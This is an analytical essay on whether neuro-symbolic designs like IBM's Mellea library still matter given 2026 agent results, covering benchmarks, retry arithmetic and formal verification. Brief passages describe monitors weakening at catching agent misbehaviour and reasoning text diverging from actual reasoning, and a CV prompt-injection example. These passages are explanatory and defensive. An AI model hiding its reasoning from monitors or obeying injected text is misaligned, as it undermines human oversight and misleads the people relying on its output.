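Counting is harder to judge. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which covers 21 visual abilities, eight models all failed the same 61.8% of counting questions in each of three runs, before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra. A symbolic counter like NS-VQA's would help a model that detects every object but miscounts them, but not one that misses some of the objects, and we can't tell from the failure rate alone which is happening.

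People have done far better than models on some tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, published in July 2026, three people averaged 96.1% on tasks such as counting connected shapes, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Stronger models have since replaced those tested. On other questions, models do better than people. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about which object is closer or further to the left, similar to those Cox's hybrids answered but about real scenes. GPT-6 Astra got 94.2% of them right and people got 87.2%. The people and the models answered different subsets, so the comparison is only indicative, but it would be wrong to say that neural networks cannot handle spatial relations.

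AI systems have therefore become much less brittle since 2018, and the brittleness that remains is more concentrated in vision. This gives Cox some support, because his best examples of brittleness always involved images.

### Reasoning, and what it runs on

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) was a severe test of Cox's division of labour between networks and symbols, though it was not designed to be one. It contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra with tools for searching the web and running code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of less than three dollars each. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

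Many of the problems are altered versions of published ones, so they are a good test of whether a model can do more than reproduce its sources. One changes a published calculation from five-dimensional spacetime to four. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas anyway. Cox predicted this sort of error from systems that learn correlations. Claude Opus 5.5 avoided it on that problem, but on another it used starting values from a published paper although the question gave different ones. Astra made neither mistake.

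The result refutes a strong reading of Cox's claim, namely that a network trained on text can't reason about cases its data never covered. It is less clearly a defeat for hybrids, because the agents also combined a network with explicit programs. The network wrote scripts for numerical and symbolic work, such as solving equations, and ordinary software ran them.

The test is also a limited measure of reasoning. Each agent attempted the full set only once under each condition, and every problem was already formulated and had a checkable answer. Chandra and colleagues report, from experience rather than measurement, that current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler one when the first proves too hard.

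The physics results support Cox's point about data. Without web access, Astra still solved 46 problems and Opus again solved 46. Some of these problems rely on formulas that a person would have to look up, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the research literature. The models reason well in unfamiliar cases after training on more material than any person could read.

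Jiayuan Mao, lead author of the Concept Learner paper, still argues that symbols reduce the amount of data needed for learning. She told Nature that a purely neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions about simple coloured objects, while her approach needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many. The reduction is real, but it is measured against a network trained from scratch. Someone with a new task in 2026 would usually start from a foundation model, so a hybrid now has to perform better than that.

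### Written reasoning as a record

Cox's criticism that AI systems are opaque changed less than his others. "Just because we build it doesn't mean we understand how it works," he told Krietzberg in 2025, adding that what we don't know about AI systems could fill encyclopedias.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which can look like NS-VQA's program trace. But NS-VQA's executor got its answer by running the listed steps, while a language model can reach its answer through different reasoning from what it writes. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour from an agent's actions and reasoning text are weakening. Hybrid systems keep their advantage in this respect, at least for the part of their work done in symbols.

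### Whether AI needs symbols

Researchers still disagree about whether neural networks need symbolic methods. In a 2025 survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the vast majority said neural networks alone would not be enough to reach human-level intelligence. Scientific American also cites Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning and then chief AI scientist at Meta, who has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn.

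The objection is presumably about training, since a rule that returns only true or false doesn't show which small adjustments to a network would help. The Concept Learner had already addressed this in 2019 with an executor that passes on probabilities.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has a different objection, which applies even if neural and symbolic methods can be combined. His 2019 essay "The bitter lesson" argued that general methods using more data and computing power repeatedly outperform those built on human insight. He told Nature that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The history of Cox's own examples supports Sutton, since Aloe, which used no hand-written rules, outperformed NS-DR on questions about collisions.

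Gary Marcus is the best-known defender of hybrid systems, and thinks the argument is now being settled in his favour. He describes neuro-symbolic AI as "a very large universe" of which researchers have explored only a tiny part. The feature lists Program-Aided Language models as an example. In these, a language model turns a question into Python code, the code produces the solution, and the model puts it back into words. If that qualifies, so does an agent that solves a physics problem by writing a script, and this broad definition lets Marcus claim some of the most impressive results of 2026 as neuro-symbolic.

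Sutton could reply that nobody crafted those scripts by hand. NS-VQA relied on operations that researchers had chosen in advance, down to "filter_brown", whereas Astra learned to program from data and chooses what to write. Both descriptions are accurate. The evidence goes against the particular hybrid Cox promoted in 2020, in which researchers design a small set of operations for each kind of problem, but not against explicit programs, which the best agents use all the time.

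## Language models as parts of ordinary software, 2025–2026

Cox wants developers to write programs that control when a language model is called, whereas the best agents of 2026 decide when to write and run a program. IBM Research calls Cox's approach generative computing, in which language models become software components with defined inputs, outputs and checks. Cox was guest coauthor of a chapter about it in *AI Value Creators* (Thomas, Zikopoulos and Soule, 2025), which criticizes the "incoherent and unstructured messy way" people build on language models.

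Later that year he gave a talk at NeurIPS, *From Agent Soup to Proper Software Design* (Cox, 2025). Its abstract describes model outputs as "intrinsically unpredictable and often wrong". Agent frameworks deal with this by letting the model's outputs direct the work, which in Cox's view makes systems hard to debug, maintain and move to another model. He presented Mellea, an open-source IBM library, as a way to put developers back in control.

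He gave the reasons more fully in a 2026 interview, IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*. Software has consistency, encapsulation, abstraction and formal guarantees. Roughly, these mean that the same input gives the same result, a programmer can use a part without knowing how it works inside, a simple command can stand for a complicated one, and for some programs a proof covers what they will do. "When your 'program' is a natural language prompt you lose that," Cox said. A developer can't safely move a prompt from one model to another, because nobody can specify how the two models differ. In 2025 he had mocked the idea of a "digital God" by asking what its specification was, and in this interview he conceded that ordinary language models, presumably including IBM's own, also lack one.

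### Imperative, inductive and generative computing

*Back to Basics*, an unsigned September 2025 post on the project's website, compares generative computing with two older kinds. In imperative computing, a programmer writes down every step, as in a program that calculates a bank balance. In inductive computing, such as image recognition, nobody knows how to write the steps down, so people collect examples and a model learns the connection between input and output. Language models are also inductive, but they can follow new instructions, which makes them a little like computers that take commands in English.

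The post then divides computing into data, operations on the data, and control flow, which decides which operation comes next. Language models are good at operations such as summarising a document. *Back to Basics* calls control flow one of their "Achilles' heels". Even the largest models drop or muddle steps in a complicated prompt, and they can't reliably go through a list a fixed number of times without help.

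A second weakness is that a model barely separates instructions from data. In a prompt injection attack, a job applicant might hide the sentence "recommend this candidate" in a CV, and a model asked to summarise the CV may follow it. Conventional software can have a similar vulnerability, but programmers have standard ways to keep commands and data apart.

### How Mellea works

Nathan Fulton, who earlier worked on proofs that keep a learning system from taking unsafe actions, built Mellea with Hendrik Strobelt, another IBM researcher. They call its basic pattern instruct-validate-repair. The developer breaks a job into small tasks in ordinary Python code. For each task, the program sends the model an instruction and a list of requirements, then checks the model's draft against the list. If the draft fails, the program sends the model a description of what was wrong and requests another draft,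 up to a set number of tries.

In a joint interview with IBM Research, Strobelt gave the example of an email inviting colleagues to an office party, which had to be engaging and no longer than 100 words. A line of code can count the words, but judging whether the email is engaging takes another call to a language model. Fulton's example was a legal brief, where a program can look up each citation and reject any case that doesn't exist.

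If every try fails, the program can at least detect the failure. Fulton thought this mattered more than a high success rate. A demonstration that works on 90% of examples is easy to build, he said, but nobody can use it for serious work if they can't tell which 10% it fails on.

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) treats the loop of generating, validating and repairing as a general pattern in programming tools that use language models. Mellea is more distinctive in making this loop the normal way to call a model, but it doesn't make developers choose the best check. In Mellea's introductory example, an email must be formal and begin with "Dear interns", and a language model judges both requirements, although code could check the greeting exactly.

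### Adapters that check answers

Many businesses want to know whether a model has hallucinated, or made up, an answer. IBM's Granite Libraries include a function for this. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* explains that the function uses an adapter, a small set of extra weights that IBM trained for one task. The adapter leaves the main model unchanged.

Suppose a chatbot has found two company documents and drafted an answer from them. Before sending it, the program calls the hallucination check. Mellea switches on the adapter, the model reads the draft in its context, and Mellea forces the output into a fixed format that the program can use. The program can then send the answer, ask for another or tell the user it couldn't find one. Cox said the function might instead ask a separate language model for a verdict. "The user doesn't need to know how that function worked," he said.

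This is encapsulation, a reasonable aim. But programmers can ignore how a sorting function works because they can rely on it to sort, whereas the hallucination check guarantees only the form of its result. IBM Research says its tools together turn unpredictable text into a "reliable, deterministic programming function", which is too strong a claim if it means that the verdict will be right.

The announcement does give accuracy figures for another adapter, which checks whether a response meets a list of requirements. On IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, IBM's smallest Granite 4.1 language model scored 51% when prompted to do this check and 84% with the adapter. These are balanced accuracies, which average the rates at which the checker accepts good responses and rejects bad ones. Guessing scores 50%, so the prompted model was barely better than chance. The adapter is much more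 accurate but still makes many mistakes.

IBM Research gives no accuracy figure there for hallucination detection. According to its abstract, the 2026 ICML talk *Generative Computing and the Future of AI Software Development* would present evidence that small components can match or beat prompting at this task for less money, but the abstract gives no figures either.

### Why retries don't remove every error

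*Generative Programming*, a page in Mellea's documentation, claims that the probability of meeting the requirements "approaches 1" as the number of permitted tries grows. This is true if the checker never passes a draft that fails them.

Suppose instead that 70% of a model's drafts are right, that each try is independent, and that the checker passes every right draft and 10% of the wrong ones. Of 100 drafts, it passes 70 right ones and 3 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

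0.03 / (0.70 + 0.03) = 0.03 / 0.73 ≈ 4%

The number of tries doesn't appear in the formula. With three tries, the program accepts a draft about 98% of the time, and more tries bring that closer to 100%, but about 4% of the drafts it accepts are still wrong. Without a checker, 30% would be wrong. To get below 4%, a developer needs better drafts or a better checker.

The 70% stays the same throughout the table, while the checker changes. The second and third rows use IBM's two scores and assume that the checker is as good at recognising right drafts as it is at catching wrong ones. IBM's figures don't show whether this is true.

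| Checker | Right drafts passed | Wrong drafts passed | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 51% balanced accuracy | 51% | 49% | 29% |
| 84% balanced accuracy | 84% | 16% | 7.5% |
| The example above | 100% | 10% | 4% |
| One that passes no wrong draft | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Errors also add up over a series of steps. Mellea's documentation notes that if each of five calls succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time, and it recommends checking each call. With the 4% checker, about 19% of five-step jobs would still contain a wrong answer that passed its check.

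In practice, tries aren't independent. Feedback should make the second draft better than the first, but a model may lack the knowledge a question requires and get it wrong every time. A checker that passes 10% of wrong drafts would then accept a wrong answer within three tries 27% of the time, and within ten tries 65% of the time, so the program would do better to give up early on such questions. The checker may also miss the same errors the drafter does, particularly if both are the same model with a different adapter.

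### Is this neuro-symbolic AI?

Kush Varshney, an IBM Fellow, said in IBM Think's *Kush Varshney wants you to rethink computing again* that generative computing takes "a slightly different tack" to bring the neural and the symbolic together. He would leave Boolean algebra to ordinary code and use language models for narrative, context and personalisation.

Cox doesn't make this link or mention neuro-symbolic AI in the abstract of his 2025 talk or in his 2026 interview. The interview marked a new agreement under which the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab took up quantum computing and became the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, with Cox still directing IBM's side. Asked how language models had changed the lab's culture, he said that its early work had felt speculative, like planting seeds across a range of technologies that included generative AI. "Now it's clear which bets paid off," he added. He didn't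 say which ones had failed. He had a good opportunity to count the hybrids among the successes and didn't, though that isn't enough to treat his answer as a verdict on them.

Generative computing probably qualifies as neuro-symbolic AI under a loose definition. Fortune's *Generative AI can't shake its reliability problem* (2024) applies the term to systems that use a language model alongside symbolic components, such as Google's AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. Mellea also combines a neural network with explicit code.

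Cox's 2020 definition was narrower, because it required the program to reason over symbols that stood for the input. Mellea keeps the explicit program, and a developer can inspect each draft, check and retry, much as one could read the steps of NS-VQA, the system that answered questions about coloured shapes. It also keeps some of what Cox called "symbolic choke points". In one of Mellea's examples, a function must classify a text as "positive" or "negative", and the rest of the program receives only that word.

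But NS-VQA's code worked out the answer from its table of objects, while most of what passes through a Mellea program is text. The code can count the 94 words in a draft email, but it doesn't represent the party or the guests, and it can't determine whether the date makes sense. The model does that reasoning, and nobody can inspect it. If the model misreads a contract and a check catches the mistake, the log will show which call failed, but not why.

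The two designs also differ in who writes the program. NS-VQA's language network wrote a new program for each question, whereas a Mellea developer writes one in advance and has the model fill in the parts that are hard to code. Mellea can therefore handle far messier material than NS-VQA could, but its developers have to foresee the steps.

### Proof checkers

Formal verification is closer to what Cox wanted from symbols. A language model can now write the proof, and a small conventional program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if the model hallucinates, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. This is the same loop as Mellea's, except that the checker passes practically no invalid proofs. It matches the last row of the table, where retries take time but don't let errors through.

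*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Anthropic's model Claude used the method to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

Fuzz tests are small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes, and they cover only the inputs they try. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), new proofs that started from 239 of these programs cover every input under 64 megabytes. The proofs establish that a program will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, but not that it will give the right answer.

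The proofs also depend on a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, credits the researchers with reducing what people have to trust, because they proved facts about the compiled code and didn't need to assume the compiler was correct. He still thinks people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties have been proved.

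Choosing the property to prove is the hard part. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of systems that translate mathematics into formal language. The test included a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. One system translated the step but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A proof checker would correctly accept the proof.

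Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the need for experts, but the example doesn't depend on trusting them. They also cite a study in which language models wrote specifications for programs, and other language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. In the earlier illustration, a checker that passed a quarter of the wrong drafts would leave almost 10% of accepted answers wrong.

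A proof checker is therefore much better than a model acting as judge when somebody can write down exactly what they want, but that isn't possible for much of the work IBM has in mind. There is no formal definition of an engaging email, and no proof can show that a summary is fair to a document. Code can check some parts of these tasks, such as lengths, formats and citations, but a fallible model has to judge the rest. Of the four things Cox said prompts had lost, Mellea restores encapsulation and abstraction fairly well. It also improves consistency, but it gives formal guarantees only for the parts that ordinary code already handled.

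### Who should control the steps

The claim that models are bad at control flow quickly became outdated. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they choose most of the steps themselves. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which it could not have done if it regularly lost its place in a list of instructions. It wrote 13 million lines of code in the proof language Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate results.

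Claude did have help from Lean, which could reject a bad step at once. An agent that needs to repeat something 500 times can also write a loop and let the computer run it. So *Back to Basics* may still be right that control flow belongs in code, but that no longer means a person has to write it. Nobody could have written it for Fermat's Last Theorem, because nobody knew beforehand what all the intermediate results would be.

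The better argument for Cox's design is that some steps must happen in a fixed order. A bank may require a person to approve each payment before it goes out, and ordinary code can enforce that rule however badly the model behaves. Fixed steps also limit a prompt injection, which can spoil the result of one call but can't add a new action to the program. Both reasons hold even for capable models, but they apply much more to routine work, such as processing invoices, than to research or unfamiliar programming problems, where finding the steps is most of the work.

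Cost is another reason, and IBM has a commercial interest here because it sells small models, which benefit most from having their work split into pieces. Strobelt said that with cheap models, a business can pay for the extra checking calls and still save money. Fulton said of the strategy, "IBM benefits by commodifying the stack and models." If free software around a model does more of the work, the makers of the largest models have less to charge for.

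In a forecast that fits the strategy, Cox told IBM Research that a model a tenth of the size can match a large one about a year later, which makes it "foolish to play in the upper end of the scale game". That may be right for processing invoices, but it is less persuasive for tasks that only the largest models can do, where a year's delay may matter a great deal.

Mellea is open source and also runs other companies' models, so it doesn't lock customers into IBM. The Granite adapters are less portable because IBM trained them for its own Granite 4.1 models. A developer who changes models has to replace the checks and measure their error rates again.

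IBM Research also states that adapters let a small model perform narrow tasks as well as large general models do. The accuracy figures in its announcement don't show this, because they compare a small Granite model with and without an adapter. To choose between a small model with Mellea and a leading agent, a business would need to compare their costs and numbers of undetected errors on the same complete job.
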